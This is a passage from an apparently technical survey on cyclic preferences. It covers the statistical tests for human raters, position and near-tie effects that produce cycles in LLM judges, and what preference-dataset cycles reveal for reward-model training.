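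With three options, the rater answers three questions twice. Each pass has eight possible answer patterns, so the two passes together have 64 possible combinations. The model has to fit the frequencies of all 64 using eight shares, one for each underlying preference pattern, and three error rates, one for each question.

A rater whose underlying preferences follow the forward cycle gives that cycle on both passes only if they make no error in six answers. A rater whose underlying ranking is ABC gives it twice only if they err on A–C both times and nowhere else. A computer finds the shares and error rates that best fit the 64 frequencies, then repeats the search with both cyclic shares fixed at zero. If the fit becomes much worse, errors and changes of ranking cannot explain the data, and at least some underlying preferences must be cyclic.

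The table compares three raters who each split evenly on every pair. Two of them change their preferences between sessions and err 10% of the time.

| Rater | Two answers to a question differ | Same ranking on both passes | Same cycle on both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every answer | 50% | 9% | 3% |
| Switches between ABC and CBA | 18% | 54% | 0.7% |
| Switches between the forward and reverse cycles | 18% | 2% | 53% |

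No test of choice proportions could tell these raters apart, but a few dozen sessions would make the difference obvious.

However, the method cannot distinguish the coin tosser from a rater who never errs but chooses afresh between ABC and CBA for each question. The true-and-error model counts changes of mind within a session as errors, and the mixture-of-rankings model, as Regenwetter and colleagues test it, does the reverse.

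### Whether successive answers are independent

Regenwetter and colleagues treat each person's 20 answers to a question as independent draws from the same probabilities. If people instead keep the same preferences for a while and then change them, answers close together in time should agree more often than answers further apart.

In his reanalysis of the Illinois experiment, Birnbaum divided each participant's answers into 20 rounds and compared every pair of rounds. For 15 of the 18 participants, agreement fell as the gap between the rounds grew. If the answers were independent, at least 15 of the 18 would show this pattern by chance only 0.4% of the time.

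Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Birnbaum’s (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates*, defended the assumption with a different test. They counted how often each participant's answer to a question changed from one repetition to the next. Someone who is evenly split and answers independently should switch 9.5 times on average over 20 answers. The number of switches differed significantly from the expected number in only about 3% of 540 tests, which is no more than chance would produce. They also objected that Birnbaum had analysed only one of the three sets of gambles, and that his results did not replicate for the same people on the other two.

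Birnbaum replied that he had found significant dependence in the other sets as well. He also pointed out that a result he would report as p = 0.05 had a p-value of 0.047 in his critics' simulations, so his method was slightly cautious. The two sides' results conflict less than they seem to, because each of the 540 tests uses only 20 answers to one question and could easily miss a slow drift that becomes clear when a researcher combines all the questions.

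A later experiment by Birnbaum gives stronger evidence. Each of 22 students completed 30 short sessions and answered every question twice per session. They contradicted themselves 13.5% of the time within a session and 18.1% of the time between sessions. For 15 of them, contradictions became significantly more common as the gap between sessions grew. Four of the other seven seemed to keep the same preferences throughout.

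Independence is therefore probably false for many people. The triangle inequality still applies, since a rater whose ranking drifts over time still produces a mixture of rankings. But the p-values are less reliable, because the usual calculations treat every answer as independent.

### The reply to Birnbaum

Regenwetter, Dana, Davis-Stober and Guo replied to Birnbaum's original objection in 2011. Their main complaint was practical. They wanted at least five options, because transitivity is too easy to satisfy with three, but five options give ten questions and 1,024 possible answer patterns. Observing each pattern 25 times on average would take 256,000 answers, whereas asking each question 25 times takes only 250.

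This comparison overstates how much data Birnbaum's method needs. A researcher does not need 25 observations of every pattern, since most patterns will hardly ever occur, and can analyse five options three at a time. Adding options does not solve the problem Birnbaum raised, because he has constructed examples with five options in which a mixture of rankings and a mixture that includes cycles give the same proportions on all ten pairs.

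Their other complaint was that pattern analysis depends on knowing when preferences change. They imagine a rater who always has cyclic preferences but switches direction in the middle of a pass:

| Question | A–B | B–C | A–C | A–B | B–C | A–C | A–B | B–C | A–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying cycle | Forward | Forward | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Forward | Forward | Forward | Reverse |
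| Answer | A | B | A | B | C | C | A | B | A |

Dividing these answers into groups of three gives the rankings ABC, CBA and ABC, with no cycles. The example is valid, but the rater has to change direction at the right moment every time. If the questions came in random order, such changes would usually produce a jumble of patterns. Birnbaum also reports simulations in which preferences changed within sessions. The true-and-error model fitted badly, as it should, but the result of its transitivity test was still correct.

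### Butler and Pogrebna's gambles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed gambles that work like Efron's dice. In one set, A pays £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, B always pays £10, and C pays £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. If the outcomes are independent, A pays more than B two thirds of the time, B pays more than C two thirds of the time, and C pays more than A five ninths of the time. A person who always picks the likelier winner will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is the forward cycle. Regret theory, in which people give extra weight to large differences between prizes, can predict the reverse cycle.

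At the University of Warwick, 100 students answered questions about 11 such sets, including one control set. They answered every question twice, with other tasks in between. In the ten main sets, 26.5% of the answer patterns were cycles. This is weak evidence by itself, because coin tosses would produce 25%.

When the questions were repeated, the students gave the same answer both times in 68% of cases. If their preferences did not change and the error rate was the same for every question, that rate would be about 20%. Someone with a firm ranking who erred that often would have less than a 2% chance of giving the same cycle both times, but the students did so 11.7% of the time.

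But error rates can differ between questions. A rater who is certain about A–B and B–C but guesses on A–C will give the same cycle twice a quarter of the time. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, therefore estimated a separate error rate for each question. He found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the 11 sets, all in the reverse direction:

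| Prizes in A; B; C (each equally likely) | Students who gave the reverse cycle twice | Estimated share with this preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| £15, £15, £3; £10; £27, £5, £5 | 26 | 51% | 40–62% |
| £9, £9, £3; £6; £16, £4, £4 | 12 | 34% | 19–52% |
| £14, £14, £2; £8; £21, £6, £6 | 17 | 38% | 24–59% |

The estimated shares are higher than the counts because many students with cyclic preferences will make at least one error in six answers.

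The 51% estimate is doubtful because the model fits that set badly. Thirty-three students gave the reverse cycle only the first time and 13 gave it only the second time, but the model requires these numbers to be about equal. The students had ranked the same gambles between the two rounds, which may have changed their preferences. The model also estimates that 37% of students had the forward cycle in this set, although nobody gave it twice. The interval for that estimate extends down to zero. The model fits the other two sets well, so they provide better evidence.

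The model's estimate of the share of students with the reverse cycle averages 18% over all 11 sets. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepted that the evidence for this direction was more convincing. He noted that he and Pogrebna had predicted that their gambles would produce cycles, but not which direction would be more common.

### Repeating the experiment with individuals

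The Warwick data include only two passes per student, so they cannot show whether a third of the students always had cyclic preferences or all of them had such preferences a third of the time. Birnbaum ran his 30-session experiment to find out. He used the three sets in the table and one other, with prizes in dollars, and each student answered every question 60 times. Seven of the 22 students showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences.

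For three of these seven, the forward cycle made up between 34% and 95% of their underlying patterns. For the other four, the reverse cycle made up between 8% and 33%. Only one student's answers were consistent with always picking the likelier winner.

Another student's answers are a real example of Birnbaum's objection. They were mixed for the first 21 sessions, but in the last eight they followed the forward cycle on all four sets, on both passes. Over the whole experiment, the student's cycle sums were between 1.5 and 1.8, and the majorities contained no cycle in any set. A researcher with only the proportions would have concluded that the student was transitive. The triangle inequality also missed two of the other six students with cyclic preferences.

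The two methods sometimes agree. Johannes Müller-Trede used the true-and-error model to reanalyse an earlier experiment on choices with unfamiliar or missing information. He found significant evidence of cyclic preferences in five of 22 participants, the same five who had violated the triangle inequality.

Birnbaum's experiment confirms that Butler and Pogrebna's gambles produce cyclic preferences in some people, but not that the cycles run in a predictable direction. For the same four sets, the estimated share of the reverse cycle fell from 33% in the Warwick data to 5% in Birnbaum's, while the share of the forward cycle changed little, from 11% to 9%. Birnbaum changed the gambles so that a single draw determined the prizes in both, and he recruited different students. Either change could explain the difference.

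The students may also have remembered and repeated some of their earlier choices, because they finished all 30 sessions within two hours. A mistake repeated from memory looks like an underlying preference, so the model would underestimate the error rate. Birnbaum swapped the positions of the two gambles between passes, so students could not repeat a choice just by pressing the same button, but they could still have recognised the gambles.

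### Which data separate the explanations

A researcher who wants to know why a pool contains a majority cycle needs each rater to compare all three pairs and to answer each question more than once. The explanations then predict different answers:

| Explanation | Same question twice in one session | All three questions in one session | The same questions in a later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differing tastes | Same answer | A ranking, but not the same one for every rater | Same ranking |
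| Random error | Answers sometimes differ, on any pair | Occasional cycles that rarely recur | As many contradictions as within a session |
| Hard comparisons | Answers differ mostly on particular pairs | Cycles that come and go with the answers on those pairs | As many contradictions as within a session |
| Changes of mind | Same answer | A ranking | Sometimes a different ranking |
| Cyclic preferences | Same answer | The same cycle on both passes | The same cycle, unless preferences change |

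Raters will often combine several of these, for example by having cyclic preferences on some days, changing their mind on others and making mistakes throughout. Birnbaum therefore estimates shares and error rates together instead of classifying each rater by eye. Varying the time between repetitions also helps, because if contradictions become more common as the gap grows, errors at a constant rate cannot fully explain them.

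Recording who gave each answer is not enough to estimate the true-and-error model if every rater sees each question only once. With three options, the frequencies of the eight answer patterns provide seven independent numbers, but the model has ten unknowns: seven independent shares and three error rates. Asking every question twice takes six answers from each rater and provides 63 independent numbers for the same ten unknowns.

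## Cycles in the judgments of a single language model

Developers now use language models, called judges, as well as people to compare responses, both to label training data and to rank other models. If one judge labels a whole dataset, a cycle in the data cannot come from differences between raters, but the other explanations still apply.

People remember some of their earlier answers and may keep the same preferences for a whole session, so many people's answers are probably not independent. A language model judge's answers are independent if the developer sends each comparison as a separate request, as developers usually do, because nothing carries over between requests. A researcher can then easily measure choice probabilities by repeating a question as often as necessary or, with some models, by reading the probability of each answer directly. But Birnbaum's method does not work on independent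 answers, because it separates errors from changes of mind by checking which answers occur together in one session. If two judges have the same choice probabilities, a researcher cannot distinguish one that follows a new ranking in every request from one that makes random errors.

### How one judge can produce a cycle

Language models usually draw their answers at random, so a judge with only slight preferences will sometimes give a cyclic set of answers. Setting the model's temperature parameter to zero nearly eliminates this randomness. But if the more probable answers themselves form a cycle, a judge that always gives them will produce the cycle every time.

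Presentation order also affects a model's judgments. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang et al., 2026) tested four judges on pairs of summaries of 200 newspaper articles, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they contradicted themselves by choosing the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. They usually favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, leaned towards the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last.

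Order effects can produce cycles when responses are nearly tied. Suppose a judge can tell that A is better than C, but cannot tell either of them from B, and picks the first response shown whenever it cannot tell. If each pair is shown in random order, the judge will always choose A over C, but will choose B over A and C over B only half the time each. It therefore gives a cycle in a quarter of passes through the three pairs, as often as a judge that chooses at random every time. Its choice probabilities contain no cycle, because it chooses each response equally often in the two close pairs.

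Finally, different criteria may decide different pairs. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, give an example with three responses and three criteria:

| | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Response B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Response C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A judge that prefers whichever response wins on two of the three criteria will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This is Condorcet's paradox with criteria in place of voters. Unlike the other causes, it makes the judge itself an intransitive rater. The cycle would remain however many times the comparisons were repeated, whichever response was shown first.

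### Llama models and Tversky's gambles

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now old models. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and five were chat or instruct models, trained further to answer users. Each model chose between pairs of gambles from five sets, three based on Tversky's experiments and two from Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's. The six question formats gave the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a bare number, with the word "dollars" or with a dollar sign. Each model answered 20 times per pair in each format, ten times with the gambles in each order.

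This gave 300 combinations of model, gamble set and format. For each, Song and colleagues calculated one Bayes factor for WST and another for the mixture of rankings, and counted a violation if the evidence against the condition was stronger than about 3 to 1. The mixture of rankings failed ten times and WST once. All 11 violations came from chat or instruct models, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the questions used percentages and dollar signs, although the gambles were the same in every format.

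By a similar standard, more than 20% of the people who chose between Tversky's gambles violated WST. But the low rate for Llama is weak evidence that the models had consistent preferences. A model that always picked the first gamble shown would choose each gamble in a pair equally often once both orders were combined. Its Bayes factor would be about 1 for WST and about 19 for the mixture of rankings, close to the maximum of 20. The mixture of rankings was consistently the best statistical model for the base versions of Llama, as we would expect if they had no preferences.

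Song and colleagues suggest that the mixture of rankings failed more often because it is stricter than WST. Order effects could also explain the difference. If a model firmly prefers A to B and B to C, but picks whichever gamble is shown first when it compares A with C, the probabilities combined across the two orders are 1, 1 and ½. These satisfy WST, but the cycle sum is 2.5, above the limit of 2 for a mixture of rankings. Analysing the two orders separately would show whether this happened.

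### How often judges give cyclic answers

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two OpenAI models that were widely used as judges at the time. Each judge took three models at a time and compared their responses in pairs, using prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard test of how well models follow instructions. For each pair, Xu and colleagues averaged the probability that the judge assigned to each response over both orders of presentation. They treated a result between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

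Their first measure is the percentage of prompts on which the three results violate transitivity. When ties are allowed, three comparisons have 27 possible outcomes. Fourteen of these violate transitivity, but only two are cycles. The others include cases where A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie. The table gives the percentage with and without the rule about ties. Without the rule, exact ties are very rare, so almost all the violations are cycles.

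| Models that wrote the responses | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart in quality | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best one far ahead, other two similar | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Worst one far behind, other two similar | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All similar | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

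GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles when the models it judged were similar, as we would expect if near-ties cause cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo if ties count as inconsistencies, but not if only cycles count. It mostly chose by position, so averaging the two orders left many pairs close to an even split. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, decided the other pairs. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so a low rate of cycles does not show that a judge is good.

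The second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict each pair's result from the other two, then averages the mismatch between the predicted and observed probabilities. It was between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The value can be high without a cycle. The formula measures the mismatch before averaging over the two presentation orders, so a judge that chooses by position gets a high value even if its averaged preferences are all ties.

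Most of GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations occurred on prompts where its preferences depended on the order in which it saw the responses. When the three models being compared were similar, its judgments violated transitivity on 68 prompts, counting ties. Only one of these was among the 217 prompts where its preferences stayed the same in both orders for all three pairs. This does not prove that order caused the other 67 violations, since near-ties make a judge both more sensitive to order and more likely to give a cycle.

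Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing before answering made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of violations from 68 to 153, or from 23 to 47 without the rule about ties. Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which they believe are not transitive when responses are closely matched.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found transitivity violations in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B. The responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset for training models on preferences. They also name a second dataset, HelpSteer2, but report no rates for it. They counted any case in which the judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C, so their figures may include cases where the judge rated A and C as tied.

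The same researchers show that direct comparison can create preferences between equally good responses. They wrote pairs of responses that followed the instructions equally well, but made one more assertive, wordy or flattering. When four judges scored each response on its own, they gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. In direct comparisons, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. Scoring each response once also rules out cycles, but it does not show whether the same judge's direct comparisons would be consistent.

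### Results from 2026

Studies published in 2026 include newer judges, though not the strongest models available at the end of the year. *Can LLMs Rank?*, a June 2026 paper on using models to set priorities, summarises earlier work as showing that cycles are common, especially with weaker judges. The new results suggest that the rate of cycles depends heavily on how researchers count them.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four LLM judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. In comparisons of coherence, between 0.8% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 4.1% (Mistral Small 3.1) of triples were cyclic. Yet between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle, and in comparisons of fluency the figure reached 67% for one judge.

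Gupta and Kumar argue that the low rate per triple understates how widespread the problem is. But each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, so if 0.8% of triples were cyclic and the cycles fell at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one. This is close to the 33% they found for Llama. For Mistral the same calculation gives about 90%, but only 50% of documents had a cycle, so its cycles were concentrated in fewer documents. In the worst document, 30% of triples were cyclic, more than the 25% that coin tosses would produce on average. Some concentration is inevitable because a single odd answer can create several cycles.

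*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports higher rates of cycles for long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It leaves out some triples in which one answer wins both its comparisons, which raises the rates because such triples cannot be cyclic.

Zarei and colleagues provide the best evidence on how many cycles remain once order effects are removed. Their judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1. From 800 triples of summaries for each judge and prompt layout, they kept only those in which the judge chose the same winner in both orders on all three pairs. In the worst cases this left between 117 and 161 triples, not many more than the 100 expected from random choices. Yet at most 1.7% of the remaining triples were cyclic for any combination of judge and layout, and none were in four of the eight combinations, whereas random choices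 would make a quarter of them cyclic.

Stable cyclic preferences therefore seem rare among the pairs these judges decided consistently. They could be more common among close pairs, where a judge's criteria are more likely to conflict, but the filter removes any triple in which order changed an answer.

### Removing cyclic labels from training data

If a judge's cycles are mostly noise, removing them should improve a model trained on its labels. Yu and colleagues tested this with a filter called ELSPR. Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, compared responses from 14 models, with each pair shown in both orders, and a smaller model learned to judge from those comparisons. The filter finds groups of responses in which a chain of preferences leads from each response to every other. It ranks the responses in each group by number of wins and deletes the labels that contradict the ranking. This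 removed about 20% of the labels.

Yu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Max was 67.96% non-transitive. This is far higher than the other rates because it measures something else, the share of responses that belong to a group in which a chain of links leads from each response to every other. A pair is linked in both directions if the judge's choice depended on the order in which the two responses were shown. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses correctly, except that it cannot tell neighbours in the ranking apart and chooses between them by position. Its judgments contain no cycle after allowing for ties, but the ties link all seven responses, so the measure is 100%.

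On this measure, the smaller model averaged 64.3% when trained on all the labels and 50.5% when trained on the filtered ones. Deleting a random 20% of the labels instead made little difference. The filter raised agreement with human raters only from 66.5% to 67.1%, so it made the model much more consistent but barely more accurate.

The improvement may come from deleting contradictory labels rather than from removing cycles. If the judge reverses its preference when a pair is presented in the opposite order, its two labels cannot both fit the filter's ranking, so the filter always deletes at least one of them. A comparison with a simpler filter that deleted only these contradictory labels would show how much removing cycles matters.

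### Several orderings inside one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, offer another explanation for inconsistent answers, which is that a single model behaves like a pool of raters with different rankings. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected millions of people's answers to such dilemmas. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

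They first tested whether one scale could explain the answers. For each triple, they measured how far P(A over C) fell below the minimum that SST sets, then compared the average shortfall with the average in data simulated from the closest single-scale model. The real shortfall was larger for every language model and task, even when they analysed each prompt and order separately. Sampling noise, order effects and changes in wording therefore cannot fully explain the violations.

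Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. A "latent ordering" is a set of scores for all 50 items. For each request, the language model behaves as if it picks one of these sets at random, with fixed probabilities, and then either follows the Bradley–Terry formula or chooses between the two items by coin toss. They do not claim that the orderings exist as separate parts of the language model.

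They count the orderings using an effective number that allows for unequal shares. Two orderings with equal shares count as 2, while shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. An asterisk marks estimates from fits that did not converge well.

| | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
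| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

A mixture has more parameters than a single ordering, so it will usually fit the same data better. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted each model to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the results for the rest. The mixture's average squared error was no higher than the single ordering's in most cases, and its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

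This is good evidence that one Bradley–Terry scale is too simple, but weaker evidence for several orderings. Hard comparisons also violate SST, and the researchers did not test a model in which some pairs are harder than others. In eight of the 28 cases in the table, the first test found too many SST violations for a single scale but the mixture found only one ordering, so something other than multiple orderings must explain those cases. They also acknowledge that they cannot separate multiple orderings from correlated noise.

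A model can also have several orderings without having several sets of values. The city task has right answers, but four models' judgments still required more than two orderings. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it 41st in its main ordering and third in two others, which have shares of 29% and 12%. This looks like unreliable knowledge about Denver rather than a difference of opinion.

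Because each request is independent, repeating single comparisons cannot show whether a model would answer consistently with one ordering. A researcher could ask several questions in the same conversation and check whether the answers fit one ordering better than answers from separate conversations do. However, a better fit might only mean that the model matches its later answers to its earlier ones.

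### What a single judge implies for human raters

A single language model judge can produce cycles in several percent of triples, so a similar rate in labels from a pool of people would not show that the people have different tastes. The rates for model judges are not a precise baseline for people, who may be less sensitive to order and may find different pairs hard to compare. But these rates show that noise, order effects and near-ties are enough to produce cycles without differences in taste.

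Cycles with these causes should mostly disappear with averaging. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to compare 20 models by their average results over all prompts. They found no cycle in its preferences when they requested each comparison repeatedly and in both orders. With one randomly ordered request per comparison, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus. A cycle that remains after averaging suggests another cause, such as differing tastes or cyclic preferences.

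Fitting a mixture of orderings would not settle the question, because a single rater can appear more divided than a large crowd. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B alone and 2.6 for the human participants in the Moral Machine, although the human data were less complete, which may have hidden some orderings.

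## What cycles in reward-model training data can show

Papers on reward models often state that human preferences contain cycles, but very few measure this in human labels of chatbot responses. Nobody seems to have published a count of majority cycles among responses to the same prompt, using enough human labels per pair to rule out sampling noise.

Many papers cite older work instead. Raheja and Pochhi write that human preferences exhibit cycles, and cite only the paper that introduced Nash learning from human feedback, a training method for such preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper along with Tversky's experiment, a book on Condorcet's paradox and an article on nontransitive dice. These works show that cycles are possible, but the cycles have different causes. Some of Tversky's participants probably had cyclic preferences, while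 Condorcet's cycles come from combining the consistent but differing rankings of several voters, and the dice cycles don't involve preferences.

### Evidence from human labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the most specific account of where cycles occur, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, with labels from both people and language models. They report that cycles typically involve near-ties between responses that differ in style but not in substance, subjective tasks with several good answers, or groups of annotators who disagree. About three quarters of the pairs they classified were objective, and a similar share were uncontroversial. Cycles and conflicting labels clustered in the remaining quarter. This is plausible, but they do not say how many cycles they found, and their list mixes differing tastes with near-ties, where noise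 is more likely to produce a cycle.

Their filter keeps a label only if the label agrees with a reward model trained on verified human judgments and passes other checks. That reward model gives each response one score, so the labels that pass cannot form a cycle, and the filter also removes the evidence. When the team reversed some of the discarded labels and added them to the training data, their best model's average benchmark score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of the discarded labels were errors, at least by the benchmarks' standards.

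Other evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) calculates the pooled proportions for a selection of models. These proportions violate some of the stronger transitivity conditions, but GPT-4 beats every other model in the selection, so any majority cycle would have to be among the other models. Noise could explain some of the violations, since the proportions are raw.

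*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a test that allows for noise. It uses 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of models, about 200 per pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any loop of models add up to zero, because each model's score is added once and subtracted once. The test compares how far these sums are from zero in the real votes and in 2,000 datasets simulated from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. A significant difference would be evidence against Bradley–Terry, but not necessarily of a majority cycle.

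The largest study, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), covers 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for models from the same lab. The paper's explanation is that near-copies are easier to compare because they differ in only a few details, which voters can focus on. This is the same pattern as in the example of the two bicycles and the pony, and differing tastes could also produce it. A voter who likes one lab's style will like it in both versions, so this taste cancels out in votes between them but still affects votes against other labs' models. Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard order.

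Arena votes are therefore good evidence that one Bradley–Terry scale is too simple, but they say little about majority cycles.

Pásztor and colleagues found cycles among the responses to 57% of prompts in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a separate reward model for each attribute and took a majority vote among the five. Each model ranks responses consistently by construction, so every cycle comes from combining the models, and the 57% does not measure how often human raters produce cycles. Each prompt also had 20 responses, which gave 1,140 triples that could form a cycle. Five random rankings would produce about 79 three-way cycles per prompt on average, but about three quarters of the real prompts had fewer than ten cycles of any length.

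### Why most datasets cannot settle the question

A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, with a separate judgment on each pair. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt. Others derive the pairs from ratings or rankings, which rules out cycles.

*LFQA-HP-1M*, for example, contains 1.3 million human preferences on 300,000 questions. At least 95% of them come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment is labeled better than another if it was written later and still has a higher score. These labels cannot form a cycle, because if A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. *LFQA-HP-1M* tests transitivity only on language model judges.

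Even when all three pairs have labels, each pair often has only one. The table shows how often three such labels form a cycle if each comes from a different, randomly chosen rater.

| Raters | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|
| Everyone ranks ABC and errs 10% of the time | 9% |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 25% |
| Half rank ABC and half rank CBA | 25% |
| Equal groups rank ABC, BCA and CAB | 33% |
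| Everyone has the forward cycle and errs 10% of the time | 73% |

Two opposed camps look exactly like people tossing coins. One third is the highest rate that any mixture of rankings can produce. If p, q and r are the three probabilities around the cycle, the chance of a cyclic triple is

p · q · r + (1 − p) · (1 − q) · (1 − r),

and when the cycle sum is between 1 and 2, this is never more than 1/3. If significantly more than a third of the triples in a dataset were cyclic, differing tastes could not be the whole explanation. A lower rate is compatible with every explanation.

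More labels per pair would show the pooled proportions, but not who holds which preferences. Raheja and Pochhi report that pairwise comparisons from a mixed pool cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. However, a rater with cyclic preferences cannot express them in a ranking. It is therefore best to ask each rater about all three pairs separately and then repeat the questions. Si describes the ideal dataset as exact choice probabilities for every person on every pair, but notes that researchers can rarely collect it.

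### Cycles created by pooling

The limits on the cycle sum, 2 for raters with rankings and 2.5 if some comparisons are hard, depend on every pair getting the same mix of raters. If the mix differs between pairs, the sum can reach 3, its maximum, even if every rater is consistent. This happened in the earlier example, where raters who rank ABC judged A–B and B–C, and raters who rank CBA judged A–C. A developer could cause it by hiring a different team for each batch of comparisons.

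A much smaller imbalance is enough for a majority cycle. If the ABC raters provide a share x of the labels on A–B and B–C, and the CBA raters provide the same share x of the labels on A–C, the cycle sum is 3x. A majority cycle appears when x is above 50%. The sum exceeds 2 when x is above 67%, and 2.5 when x is above 83%.

A developer can avoid this problem by assigning raters to pairs at random. If it recorded who gave each label, and every group judged every pair, it can also correct the problem afterwards by weighting the labels so that each group counts equally on every pair.

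Pooling different prompts can also create cycles. Suppose one person ranks three chatbots A > B > C on coding prompts, B > C > A on writing prompts and C > A > B on maths prompts. If there are equal numbers of each type of prompt, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of prompts. The cycle appears even though the only rater has a consistent ranking on every prompt. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* warns that pooling votes across prompts and people can create cyclic patterns in Arena data. It also notes that the platform chose which models to compare.

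Chatbots can form a cycle even on a single prompt with a single rater who gives every response a fixed score. A chatbot writes a different response each time, so its score varies from response to response like the roll of a die, and Efron's dice show that this variation is enough for a cycle.

A cycle among chatbots is a problem for a leaderboard but not necessarily for a reward model, which scores one response to one prompt and so can rank the chatbots' coding answers in one order and their writing answers in another. The only cycles it can't represent are those among responses to the same prompt.

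An experiment with language model judges in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* shows that the level of analysis matters. When judges chose among three answers, adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from the original. This effect was clear when choices were pooled over prompts but weaker within a prompt.

### A worked diagnosis

Imagine that 200 people compare three responses to one prompt, and that each person answers all three questions. Their answers fall into these patterns:

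| ABC | BCA | CAB | ACB | BAC | CBA | Forward cycle | Reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 48 | 44 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

A beats B by 128 to 72 (64%), B beats C by 134 to 66 (67%), and C beats A by 116 to 84 (58%).

Sampling noise is the first explanation to check, because a cycle that would disappear with more labels needs no other explanation. The test depends on the cycle's weakest majority, here 116 of 200 labels. Noise is an unlikely explanation, since 200 fair coin tosses produce at least 116 heads only about 1.4% of the time. But if the developer had searched 1,000 prompts for cycles and found this one, the evidence would be much weaker, because chance alone could produce as many as 14 cycles this strong.

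If the cycle is real, the raters can't all share one ranking, even if some comparisons are hard. Every rater judged every pair, so uneven assignment of raters to pairs can't have caused the cycle.

The cycle sum is 0.64 + 0.67 + 0.58 = 1.89. This is below 2, so raters with different rankings could have produced it, but so could raters who change their minds or have cyclic preferences. A sum significantly above 2 would have shown that some raters find certain pairs much harder than others or have cyclic preferences.

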